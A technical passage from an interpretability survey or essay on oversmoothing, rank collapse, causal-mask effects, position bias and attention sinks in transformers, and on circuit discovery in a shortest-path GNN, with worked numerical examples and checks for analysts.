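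Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation makes no difference to whether token states converge. Wu and colleagues disproved this with a two-token example. The first token attends only to itself, the second gives both tokens equal weight, and the value matrix turns $(x, y)$ into $(x, 2x + y)$. The states start at (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first token's message is (0, 1), so its state doesn't change. The second token's own message is (−0.5, −1.87), and averaging it with (0, 1) gives (−0.25, −0.43). Scaling this back to length 1 restores (−0.5, −0.87), so the states stay apart at any depth. Without the scaling, the second state continues from (−0.25, −0.43) to (−0.13, 0.03), (−0.06, 0.39) and (−0.03, 0.63), and approaches (0, 1).

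More generally, they prove that with a causal mask, normalisation and suitable weights, the states can settle at any rank from one to the maximum, and that for a substantial set of inputs the states never converge to rank one. This shows that such weights exist, but not that training will find them. For some weights, the states converge to one point despite normalisation. This happens when every value matrix only rotates or reflects, provided that information can travel between any two tokens and the initial states are linearly independent. For a causal mask, the proof instead assumes that no two initial states have a negative cosine.

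### What residual connections change

None of these convergence theorems covers residual connections. To see why they matter, take two tokens with states 1 and 0, and let each layer add the pair's mean to both:

| | First state | Second state | Difference | Difference ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After one layer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After two layers | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

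The difference stays at 1, but its relative size halves at each layer. After ten layers the states are 512.5 and 511.5. Energy shows no convergence, while a relative measure shows a great deal. In a model that normalises before attention, the relative measure is closer to what the next heads receive, although their weights can amplify a small difference. Rounding can erase the difference, because both numbers become 512 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

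The outcome also depends on the value weights. If each layer subtracts the mean instead, the states become 0.5 and −0.5 and stay there, because the subtraction removes their common part and leaves only the difference. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner argue more generally in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) that convergence in transformers is not inevitable and depends on the eigenvalues of the value and output weights.

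Dong and colleagues proved only that, with residual connections, infinitely many settings of the weights keep the spread from shrinking at any depth. Their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, so the layers do nothing. When they removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the states rapidly converged. This shows that the connections matter in those models, but it exaggerates attention's effect in normal use, because removing them also gives the MLPs inputs unlike any in their training.

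Another of their experiments compared the routes information can take through a transformer, since residual connections let it pass through a head in some layers and skip the rest. They trained small transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then ran only the routes that pass through a given number of heads. Routes through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, while long routes did little better than guessing. If larger models behave the same way, an analyst tracing messages should check short routes first.

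Keeping the states distinct doesn't guarantee that depth is useful. According to Arroyo and colleagues, Alman and Song (2025) showed that even with residual connections, a network with small weights undergoes "layer collapse", in which a single layer could approximate all of its layers. For example, if two layers each add 1% to a state, together they multiply it by 1.0201, almost the same as the 1.02 from one layer that adds 2%. If each layer adds 100%, the two layers multiply the state by 4, while one layer that adds both increases at once multiplies it by only 3. Large weights are therefore necessary for depth to matter, though the theorem doesn't show that they are sufficient.

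Dussolle and Liò (2025), in *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?*, found a related tension in attention over groups of three or more tokens. Computing this attention efficiently for all tokens requires small weights and states, and the paper's convergence theorems apply under those same conditions.

### When convergence does harm

Suppose a network has to separate two classes, with states 1 and 3 in one class and 11 and 13 in the other. Several layers later, the states are 5.9 and 6.1 in the first class and 7.9 and 8.1 in the second. The variance has fallen by 96%, so the states have converged by any measure of absolute spread. But the gap between the class means has gone from 5 times the spread within a class to 10 times, so the classes are easier to separate. Arroyo and colleagues report that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) similarly found that not all GNNs oversmooth and that oversmoothing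 doesn't necessarily harm performance.

Zhang and Papyan found that some smoothing may even help. They replaced ordinary attention heads with "Laplacian heads", which output a token's own value minus the attention-weighted mean:

$$\text{head}_i = v_i - \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

For states 1 and 0 with equal attention weights, the ordinary head in the earlier example changed the mean of the states but not the difference between them. A Laplacian head changes the difference and keeps the mean at 0.5. With a value weight of 1, it turns the states into 1.5 and −0.5, and with a value weight of −1, it makes both of them 0.5. The model can therefore learn to increase or reduce the differences directly.

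They trained GPT-2-style models with 135 million, 477 million and 1.45 billion parameters. Replacing every head reduced the prediction error from 0.878 to 0.874 bits per byte of text at the smallest size, from 0.762 to 0.757 at the middle size and from 0.685 to 0.679 at the largest. At the largest size, the token states of the models with replaced heads needed fewer principal components to cover 99% of the variance, which means more smoothing. A smaller share of the variance was between tokens with the same next token, and a larger share was between tokens with different next tokens, much as in the two-class example.

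Other modifications make states less alike and also improve performance. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) let attention scores carry over from one layer to the next. This greatly reduced the cosine similarity of token states in GPT-2 Medium and lowered its perplexity from 20.85 to 19.61. In graph transformers, the gates that Liu and colleagues added to attention heads preserved 73% of the initial diversity of node states after 16 layers, compared with 51% without gates. Performance also improved on five benchmarks. All these modifications change other things besides similarity, so none of them shows that a change in smoothing caused the improvement.

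The harm may come from training. Arroyo and colleagues point out that a GNN should be able to learn weights that counteract smoothing, and they attribute its failure to vanishing gradients, drawing on a 2025 study by several of them. If each layer shrinks differences to 0.8 of their size, about 1% is left after 20 layers. The gradient shrinks by the same factors as it passes back through the layers, so the early layers receive almost no signal about how to improve. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) cites a similar finding that rank collapse at the start of training makes gradients vanish in transformers.

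*Force without transmission* (2026) tested a repair on networks of 9 to 11 million parameters whose states had collapsed after the researchers weakened the residual connections. An extra training objective pushed the states apart, but almost none of its gradient reached the attention weights in the layers that completed the collapse. Restoring the residual connections let the gradient through and the rank recovered, but the prediction error didn't return to a healthy network's level, so a normal rank is not enough to show that a model works normally.

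The gradient explanation implies that a model that trained well has probably avoided the worst form of collapse. But we still need to measure how much the token states differ at a particular layer.

### Measurements in trained models

In Masumura and Taki's unmodified GPT-2 Medium, the most common cosine similarity between tokens was about 1 in layers 12 and 24 of 24. Raw cosine similarity can't show whether the token states have fully collapsed or only share a large component, since both would give values near 1.

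Wu and colleagues used several measures on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. In BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, cosine similarity between token states generally rose with depth, but the states kept full rank. Their smallest singular value, which measures how far they extend in their narrowest direction, also stayed well above zero. The states pointed in similar directions but remained distinct, like the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1).

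*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compares four sizes of GPT-2 and five Pythia models with two random baselines. It uses 150 passages of 128 tokens and measures the share of variance in the top eight directions, averaged over layers. One baseline uses random vectors with a matching mean and variance, and the other shuffles the tokens.

| Model | Real text | Shuffled | Random vectors |
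|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.572 | 0.370 | 0.160 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 |

All nine models exceeded both baselines. Pythia 160M had the highest share, but shuffling the tokens reproduced most of it, so its apparent collapse depends little on token order. The random baseline varies between models because it depends on vector length, so 0.57 in one model and 0.77 in another aren't directly comparable.

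These figures describe attention keys, not token states. A key can omit differences that remain in the state, so the states may not have converged even if the keys are concentrated. The shuffled baseline is also hard to interpret. Balasubramanian describes it as permuting the token positions within each sequence, but rearranging finished vectors doesn't change the distances between them, as Balasubramanian notes for graphs. The shuffle must have changed the vectors in some other way, and the meaning of the baseline depends on how they changed.

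Another control compared 12-layer Pythia models trained from different random seeds. Between two models with different initial weights, the share of variance in eight directions differed by at most 0.016 at any depth, but the directions themselves were quite different. A retrained copy of a model therefore may not have the same dominant direction as the original.

To separate the effect of learned attention from that of ordinary averaging, Balasubramanian compared a GNN that had learned attention with one of the same depth and width that averaged with fixed weights. Both were trained on the three university web-page graphs that El and colleagues had used. Balasubramanian measured the share of node-state variance in the top four directions, so this comparison does concern states.

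| Graph | Share, attention | Share, fixed | Extra collapse | Accuracy, attention / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 0.969 | 0.686 | 0.284 | 0.622 / 0.405 |
| Texas | 0.956 | 0.773 | 0.183 | 0.568 / 0.649 |
| Wisconsin | 0.942 | 0.848 | 0.094 | 0.667 / 0.549 |

Learned attention produced more collapse on all three graphs, so fixed averaging can't explain the whole effect. The more collapsed network was also more accurate on two of these small graphs, which is further evidence that collapse by this measure doesn't imply poor performance.

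Arroyo and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the attention matrices for several heads in early layers of Gemma 7B. They found many of these heads highly contractive, meaning that repeated application shrinks the differences between tokens. However, a causal mask makes every entry above the attention matrix's diagonal zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, which are the weights that tokens give themselves. In a head where every token attends to the one before it, all the eigenvalues are zero except the first token's, which is 1. Yet applying this head once turns the values (a, b, c) into (a, a, b), which keeps two of the three. Small eigenvalues describe the effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly without residual connections, which a transformer doesn't do.

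This evidence comes mostly from small or old models. The nine-model study has a single independent author, and its largest model has 2.8 billion parameters. Gemma 7B is larger, but the evidence from it covers only a few heads. Anyone working on a current model should measure its states directly.

### A check before probing or patching

If the states had converged completely, every probe for a property that varies between tokens would perform at chance. A large shared component affects probes much less. For example, a linear probe can separate (10, 1) from (10, −1) using the second coordinate. It may still miss a small difference if its training penalises large weights, as is common, so the analyst should rescale each coordinate to a standard mean and spread before fitting the probe.

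If token states had converged, patching between prompts would show that the prompts differ, but not where the model had stored the relevant information. Suppose every token in one prompt has the state 3 and every token in another has the state 7. Copying a state from the second prompt into any position the model later uses in the first would have a large effect, whichever token the state came from. Swapping two tokens' states within a prompt would have no effect, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither state mattered.

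To check for convergence at a given layer, the analyst records the token states for many texts, both before and after normalisation. For each text, the analyst computes the mean cosine between token states, their relative spread and the number of components that cover 99% of their variance, both before and after subtracting a mean taken from the other texts. If the cosine is high before the subtraction and low after it, the similarity came from a component common to all the texts. If it remains high, the tokens in each text share something specific to that text, possibly its topic, so a high cosine alone doesn't show that the tokens have lost their differences.

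The shuffled comparison requires shuffling the tokens of each text and running the model again, because rearranging the recorded states changes none of these measures. If the shuffled texts give similar values, the concentration probably comes from the choice of tokens or from the model itself. The states could still have converged in both the real and shuffled texts. To estimate how much concentration to expect by chance, the same measures can be computed on as many random vectors as there are tokens, with the same dimension as the states.

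The most direct test is to train a probe to predict each token's identity or position from its state, then measure its accuracy on separate texts. If accuracy stays well above chance while cosine similarity rises, the states still differ enough to probe for that property. If accuracy falls to chance and the relative spread is close to zero, convergence is a likely cause. If only accuracy falls, the model may have replaced that property with others, so it's worth trying a second property, such as the next token.

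To test whether the model uses the remaining differences, the analyst can replace every token's state at the layer with the mean state across its prompt, then run the remaining layers. If the predictions hardly change across many prompts, the later layers make little use of the differences between tokens, even if a probe can still find them.

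## Accounting for the causal mask

Whether token states converge, and on what, also depends on which tokens can exchange information. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, the causal mask lets information pass between tokens only from earlier to later ones, so information that leaves a token cannot return to it. For $n$ tokens, the mask leaves $n(n+1)/2$ directed edges, counting each token's edge to itself, compared with $n^2$ in a complete graph.

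### States that later text can't change

Token $i$ receives nothing from the tokens after it, so its state in every layer depends only on the text up to $i$ and stays the same however the text continues. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) point out in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* that this makes generation efficient, because the model doesn't have to revisit earlier steps to produce a new token. It can store the keys and values of a prefix and reuse them for any continuation.

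The causal mask also makes some analysis easier. If two prompts share their first 50 tokens, they share every state at those tokens, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from later ones. Patching a state at token 30 can't affect tokens 1 to 29 in any layer, so if an experiment shows such an effect, the code has a bug. And if two tokens hold the same information, the later one may have got it from the earlier one, but not the reverse.

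The causal mask prevents mutual adjustment between positions. In the shortest-path network described at the start, neighbouring nodes can repeatedly correct each other's distances. In a decoder processing "the bank of the river", the state at "bank" never reflects "river". A probe at "bank" therefore can't use "river" to tell riverbanks from banks that hold money, so the analyst should look for the resolved meaning at "river" or later.

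When a question follows a document, the causal mask keeps the question from affecting the document's states, so the model can't have marked the relevant passage in them. It can mark the passage if the question comes first.

### Where masked averaging leads

Suppose two tokens have states 1 and 0, and each layer has no residual connection and replaces each token's state with the unweighted mean of all the states that token can attend to.

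| | No mask, first | No mask, second | Mask, first | Mask, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| After three layers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |

With the causal mask, the first token's state stays fixed and the second token's state approaches it. The contribution of the second token's starting value halves in each layer. Without the mask, the two states would meet at the midpoint of their starting values.

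Karagodin and colleagues proved a similar result for attention with residual connections and normalisation but no MLPs. They treat depth as continuous time and token states as points moving on a sphere. If the value matrix is the identity, every token's state converges to the first token's starting state, for any query and key matrices and almost any starting states.

With other value matrices, the first token moves too. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that if the value matrix is diagonalisable and its eigenvalues are distinct, real and positive, the tokens end up in two clusters at opposite points of the sphere, along the direction that the matrix stretches most. Nguyen, Do and colleagues proved part of this conjecture in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) and extended it to weights that change over time, which matters because a real transformer has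 different weights in each layer.

These results apply to unlimited depth, and convergence can be very slow. In one simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 tokens had gathered into seven clusters by time 150, which barely moved until at least time 500, although by the theorem they must eventually merge. A model with a few dozen layers may well stop at such an intermediate stage. Average similarity would then be misleading. For example, two tight clusters of equal size at right angles have a mean cosine of about 0.5, which might suggest that all the tokens are moderately alike.

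### Counting routes

The first token's advantage also shows up in the number of routes by which information can reach the end of a prompt. A route from token $i$ to the last token $n$ has one step per layer, and each step either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. Over $L$ layers the steps must cover $n-i$ places, and the number of ways to divide these places among the layers is

$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}.$$

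With five tokens and three layers, the first token must move four positions in three steps to reach token 5, which gives $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ routes. The table also shows how much each token contributes to the final state of token 5 under three attention patterns. Each contribution is calculated by multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products. In the last two columns, each new state is half the old state and half the head's output, as in attention rollout.

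| Token | Routes | Uniform attention, no residual | Uniform attention, residual | Attention to previous token, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 21% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 8% | 14% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 11% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 1% | 22% | 12.5% |

In the last column, the first token has the most routes but no influence. Each layer reaches back only one place, so three layers reach no further than token 2. Counting routes weights them all equally, but a trained model gives most of them almost no weight. For 1,000 tokens and 32 layers, the first token has about $10^{59}$ routes and the last has one, but that doesn't make the first $10^{59}$ times as important.

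The counts also depend on which position produces the answer. If ten blank tokens follow the five, the number of routes from token 5 to the new end rises from 1 to 66, while the number from token 1 rises from 15 to 120. Lee uses a similar argument to explain an earlier finding that "pause tokens" helped more at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. Pause tokens are learned blanks that give a model extra computation before it answers. Lee's explanation fits the finding, but the benefit could also come from extra computation after the model has read the whole prompt.

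### A bound on sensitivity

Over-squashing is the loss of a distant node's influence when too much information must fit into a fixed-size state. In a GNN, information from a node several steps away shares that state with information from all the other nodes within that distance, and the number of those nodes can grow exponentially with distance. In a decoder, every earlier token is only one step away, but the model predicts the next token from the last token's final state, which must hold all the information from the prompt needed for that prediction.

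In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero and colleagues measure this by how much the last token's final state $y_n$ changes when the initial state of token $i$ changes slightly. They prove a bound built from weighted routes:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial h_i^0} \right\rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{\text{routes } i \to n} \;\prod_{\text{steps } k \to j} \bar w_{jk}, \qquad \bar w_{jk} = \frac{w_{jk}}{\beta} + \delta_{jk}.$$

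Each step from token $k$ to token $j$ uses the attention weight from that step's layer. The term $\delta_{jk}$ represents the residual connection and is 1 when a step stays at the same token and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ covers the MLPs and the final normalisation. The derivation assumes that attention weights don't depend on the input and that normalisation only divides a state by a constant $\beta$. A GNN bound that Arroyo and colleagues review has much the same form, with one factor for the model and another for the graph.

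Suppose also that every layer has the same attention weights, that every token after the first attends to at least two tokens, and that the constants take convenient values. The bound then becomes a power of the half-and-half matrix used in attention rollout. As depth grows without limit, only the first token keeps any influence.

The bound is a better guide to influence than a plain count, but it doesn't measure influence. Effects along different routes can cancel, as messages within a layer can, but the bound adds up their sizes. $C$ can also be very large. If each MLP's output can change by as much as its input, and $\beta$ is 1, $C$ doubles with each layer and exceeds 4 billion after 32 layers. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing positions than for predicting how large an effect will be.

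Treating the attention weights as fixed causes a different error, as it did in the effect graphs. A token with a value vector of zero sends no message, but changing its score still changes every other token's weight. A token can therefore matter even if its route-based estimate is small.

### Position bias

In the table of routes, uniform attention with a residual connection gave 33% to the first token, 22% to the last and less to those in between. This resembles "lost in the middle", a known weakness where language models use information from the middle of a long prompt less than information from either end.

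*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) uses a graph argument to explain the advantage of early tokens. Tokens in deeper layers attend to states that already contain information from the start of the text, so the influence of early tokens grows with depth. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset this. The paper derives similar results for sliding-window attention and for prefix masks, which let the tokens in an opening stretch attend to each other in both directions.

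Its theorem for stacked attention predicts that influence will collapse entirely onto the first token as depth grows, which doesn't happen in trained models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the mismatch to the missing residual connection. They let attention have a different share $\lambda_t$ in each layer $t$, with the residual connection supplying the rest:

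$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights. For bounded weights and states, they prove that influence collapses onto the first token if the shares $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity over unlimited depth. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some influence on its own final state.

For two tokens with uniform masked attention, the second keeps a fraction $1-\lambda_t/2$ of its own share in each layer. If $\lambda_t$ is always 0.1, it keeps 19% after 32 layers, and its share approaches zero as more layers are added. If $\lambda_t$ starts at one half and halves in each layer, its share levels off at about 58%. A real model has a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the model "collapses", but it does show that the total amount of mixing matters more than depth alone.

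They also compared these weighted routes with the influence of input tokens in trained models, which they measured using gradients and by blanking out tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone, and 0.09 when it also used a residual share estimated for each layer. Giving the residual connection a fixed half share, as standard rollout does, was about as bad as leaving it out. Anyone using rollout on a decoder should therefore estimate the residual share for each layer.

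Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the position bias to the architecture, but their routes use attention weights from trained models and, for models with rotary encodings, the value and output matrices as well. The close match shows that average influence follows the weighted routes, but it doesn't separate the effect of the mask from what the model learned in training. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn to prefer recent tokens because nearby text is usually more helpful for predicting the next word.

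### When different prompts give the same final state

Representational collapse occurs when two different prompts give almost the same final state at the last token. Barbero and colleagues prove that this happens for a long enough prompt and a copy of it with the last token repeated. They assume that token states stay bounded and that the effect of positional encodings fades to zero with distance.

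The proof relies on the fixed prefix, which gives both prompts identical states up to the original last token. The extra copy therefore only adds one term to a weighted mean over many tokens, and the effect of one term shrinks as the prompt grows. The residual connection makes no difference because both prompts end in the same token. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

As a numerical example, if a prompt contains one token with value 0 followed by $m$ tokens with value 1, and the last token takes a plain mean of all the values, the result is $m/(m+1)$. This is 0.9524 for 20 ones and 0.9545 for 21, and both round to 0.953125 in bfloat16. Later layers that receive only this number therefore produce the same output for both counts. A real model has many heads and thousands of coordinates in each state, so the point at which it can no longer separate counts is harder to predict.

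The theorem doesn't cover prompts that differ only in their last token, because the residual connection can keep those tokens apart. Lee, however, describes the collapse as affecting such prompts. The theorem also assumes that positional encodings fade with distance, which Barbero and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true of rotary encodings. In their tests on a single untrained layer, though, the collapse occurred with rotary, ALiBi and absolute encodings, and with no positional encoding.

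The theorem also gives no minimum prompt length, and a head with a large enough gap between scores can pick out a single token in quite a long prompt. If one token's score is 10 higher than all the others, its exponential is about 22,000 times larger, so it still gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens.

In Gemma 7B, the collapse appeared at short lengths for repetitive text. Barbero and colleagues asked the model to count the 1s in a sequence of 1s, then asked again with one more 1 added. At a length of about 50, the final states for the two prompts differed by little more than the rounding error. The difference shrank more slowly for random digits. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

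An analyst can check for this by running only the longer prompt and comparing its last two states. Because the prefix doesn't change, the second-to-last state is the same as the last state of the shorter prompt.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024. They showed it a long run of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. Once the sequence reached about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. A hint to check carefully helped, and so did replacing the run of ones with alternating digits. When asked to count, it often answered 100 for sequences of different lengths, as if it were estimating.

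"Transformers Need Glasses!" attributes the difference in how well Gemini copies the first and last digits to the number of routes from each digit to the final token. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited to Gemini's answers, which don't show where in the model the information was lost. The paper's collapse theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns a repeated final token and the zero here appears only once.

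Those past failures are weak evidence of how current models behave. The 300-digit threshold came from one model and one kind of prompt, and design changes can move it. Gemma 2, for example, added sliding-window attention, which Barbero and colleagues consider a good remedy because it limits how many tokens share a head's attention. A model that can run code can also use a program to count, although it still has to copy the sequence into the program correctly. Rerunning the test takes only a few prompts and would show how a current model handles long repetitive text.

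### Attention sinks as a brake

If too much mixing blurs the states, a trained model might learn to mix less. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks reduce mixing in this way. The first token's value vector usually has a small norm, so a head that gives it most of its attention outputs almost nothing, and the residual connection carries the receiving token's state forward nearly unchanged. In the paper's multi-head version of the sensitivity bound, such a head adds little to the routes between the other tokens.

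The apostrophe head mentioned earlier, in the first layer of Gemma 7B, shows how this works. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example and the start-of-text token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and hardly any otherwise. The sharp heads described earlier, which attend to the current token or the previous one, limit mixing in a different way, by putting weight on very few routes.

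The argument predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 and much more common at longer ones, while the models reached similar prediction errors. In the Llama 3.1 family, they counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average:

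| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit the simpler idea that more heads have nothing useful to do at most tokens in longer texts and in larger models.

In a more direct test, the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the start-of-text token. But removing this token may simply break the model. In one of their small models, trained with the token always first, removing it cut the share of heads with sinks from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could come from similar damage as well as from the loss of sinks that limit the spread.

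In other small models, trained without a start-of-text token, about 65% of heads formed sinks at whatever token came first, so position matters more than the token itself.

### Why the first token?

A head could also avoid mixing if every token attended only to itself, making the attention matrix diagonal. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) examined why models mostly use sinks instead. Heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B.

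One reason is that a diagonal head still changes the token by adding the token's own value vector. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under conditions they found to hold in trained models, a head can output zero only by attending to the sink. Values that cancel or vanish would also give zero, but other tokens may need those values later.

The other reason is that training usually penalises large weights, and a sink needs smaller weights than a diagonal pattern. A sink needs only one direction in the query and key matrices that all tokens share, while a diagonal pattern has to distinguish every token from every other. For $T$ perpendicular token states and a margin of $\kappa$ between the scores, the penalty is $\kappa\sqrt{T}$ for a sink and $\kappa T$ for a diagonal. With 100 tokens, that is $10\kappa$ against $100\kappa$. The full comparison hasn't been rigorously extended to rotary encodings,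 which many current models use.

They also tested whether denser attention makes tokens more alike. In theory, the value and output matrices can counteract the mixing. In four trained models, about half the heads met a condition that guarantees more similarity as attention becomes more uniform, and few met the condition that guarantees less. This supports the idea of a brake on mixing, but a head switched off for other reasons would also slow the mixing.

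There are several rival explanations for sinks. Lee describes one in which a head's attention weights must add up to a fixed total, so the attention has to go somewhere even when there is no relevant token, and every token can see the first one. This is compatible with the brake. Arroyo and colleagues cite a finding that adding gates to attention prevented sinks from appearing, which is also compatible, because a gate gives the head another way to keep its output small.

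Lee also attributes sinks to the position bias of the causal graph, but I doubt that this bias alone is enough to produce them. In the table of routes, uniform attention without a residual connection gives the first token 67% of the influence on the final state, even though no token gets more than its equal share of attention, so there is strong position bias with no sink. A sink with a short value vector may even reduce the first token's influence on the output.

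Súkeník and colleagues review other accounts in which the sink has an active role. It may add a shared vector that marks tokens for later layers, help with counting, or serve as a fixed reference point. Cunningham and Cirone found that shrinking the first token's value vector was harmful. This favours an active role of some kind, because a pure off switch should work just as well with a value of zero. The brake probably explains part of what sinks do, and different heads may use sinks differently.

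### Comparing routes with patching

An analyst should keep the first token in the prompt but report it separately. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token and 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 to three others. Leaving out the first token and rescaling gives the others 60%, 25% and 15%, which makes the head look much more active than it is unless the 0.80 is reported too. Averages of similarity or message size should also be computed both with and without the first token, because its state and value vector are often unlike those of other tokens.

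To check a route-based account, the analyst first computes the weighted routes to the last token, estimating a residual share for each layer. The analyst then patches the initial state of each token in turn, using another prompt of the same length, and records how much the answer changes. If the two methods rank the tokens in broadly the same order over many prompts, the routes are a fair guide to average influence.

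Disagreements at particular tokens are more informative. If the routes indicate a large effect but patching finds a small one, the messages may cancel, later layers may not use them, or the replacement may have been too similar to the original. If patching finds a large effect that the routes don't indicate, the token may be changing where other tokens attend. Rerunning the patch with the attention weights held at their original values tests this, since any effect from redirected attention should then disappear.

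The analyst can separate position from content by moving the same sentence to the start, middle and end of a prompt, as long as the rest of the text still makes sense. If the sentence's effect under patching follows the predicted profile, position explains much of its influence. If the effect stays about the same, the model probably finds the sentence by its content.

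## Inferring the algorithm from successive layers

Knowing which tokens influence an answer doesn't explain how the model computes it. To find out, an analyst can try to match each layer to one step of an algorithm, since many algorithms, like neural networks, work in rounds. This works well in some small GNNs but is harder in transformers, because attention doesn't have to follow the edges of the problem's graph.

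### One layer per step

The shortest-path network that He and colleagues studied has two layers, each of which can carry out one step of Bellman–Ford. Because the network aggregates by taking the minimum, it only has to learn to add an edge length to a distance and pass on the result. Researchers call such a match between a network's structure and an algorithm "algorithmic alignment". The team trained the network on a few graphs of at most six nodes, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes.

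Their method for finding circuits, MINAR, compares each graph with a corrupted copy in which every edge has length zero and the starting distances are swapped, so that the source starts at 1,000 and every other node at 0. It scores the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ by edge attribution patching, averaged over the nodes $V$ of each graph and then over all the graphs $\mathcal{G}$:

$$S_{ij} = \left|\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} (z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{v})\, g_j^{v} \right|$$

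Here $z_i^v$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are neuron $i$'s activations at node $v$ on the original and corrupted graphs, and $g_j^v$ is the slope of the loss with respect to neuron $j$ at that node. Scoring all 18,240 connections takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of graphs.

Keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave some that aren't on a complete path from input to output. Suppose an input x reaches an output y through two neurons, a and b, with scores of 5 for x→a, 1 for a→y, 3 for x→b and 4 for b→y. The top two connections, x→a and b→y, don't form a path. MINAR instead takes the top connection and adds the highest-scoring complete path through it, x→a→y. It then does the same for the next-highest connection not yet in the circuit, b→y, which adds x→b→y. Every connection in the resulting circuit is on a path from input to output, so the analyst can run the circuit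 as a separate network.

The loss in this table is the sum of the relative errors at all nodes within two steps of the source, averaged over the test graphs.

| | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone (10 connections) | 0.0545 |
| Network without the circuit | 21,871 |

The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary. Simply ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same circuit, probably because the training penalty had shrunk most of the other weights. So this success is little evidence of how well the scores would work on a network trained without such a penalty.

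The weights of a circuit this small can also show how it carries out a step. In another version of the experiment, nodes didn't receive their own state as a message, so the update function had to compare the best distance offered by a neighbour, $n$, with the node's current distance, $s$. The weights of the resulting 17-connection circuit approximately compute

$$\min(n, s) = n - \max(0,\, n - s).$$

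If the current distance is 5, an offer of 7 gives 7 − 2 = 5, and an offer of 4 gives 4 − 0 = 4.

The main network generalised after about 1,000 passes through its training data, when its circuit still had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 passes and 10 by 3,000. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, had circuits that did the same job with different neurons. An algorithm can therefore stay the same while the circuit that implements it changes.

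### A shortcut that the tests missed

He and colleagues also trained a network to find shortest distances and, at the same time, identify which nodes are reachable from the source. The standard algorithm for reachability is breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the source one edge at a time and ignores edge lengths. The network classified every node in the test set correctly, even though the test graphs were much larger than the training graphs.

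MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections for both tasks, almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. Its output for reachability was

$$2.6463 - 0.2927\, d,$$

where $d$ is the neuron that represents the shortest distance. The network calls a node reachable if this is positive, which means if $d$ is below about 9. Nodes that the source can't reach keep a very large distance, so the rule works on them. But it should also reject a reachable node whose path is long enough, which breadth-first search would never do. He and colleagues' test set didn't expose this, and the analyst would have to build graphs with very long edges to check it.

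On its own, the circuit classified 98.3% of nodes correctly. Removing it reduced the network's accuracy to 82.0%, which is what it would score by labeling every node reachable.

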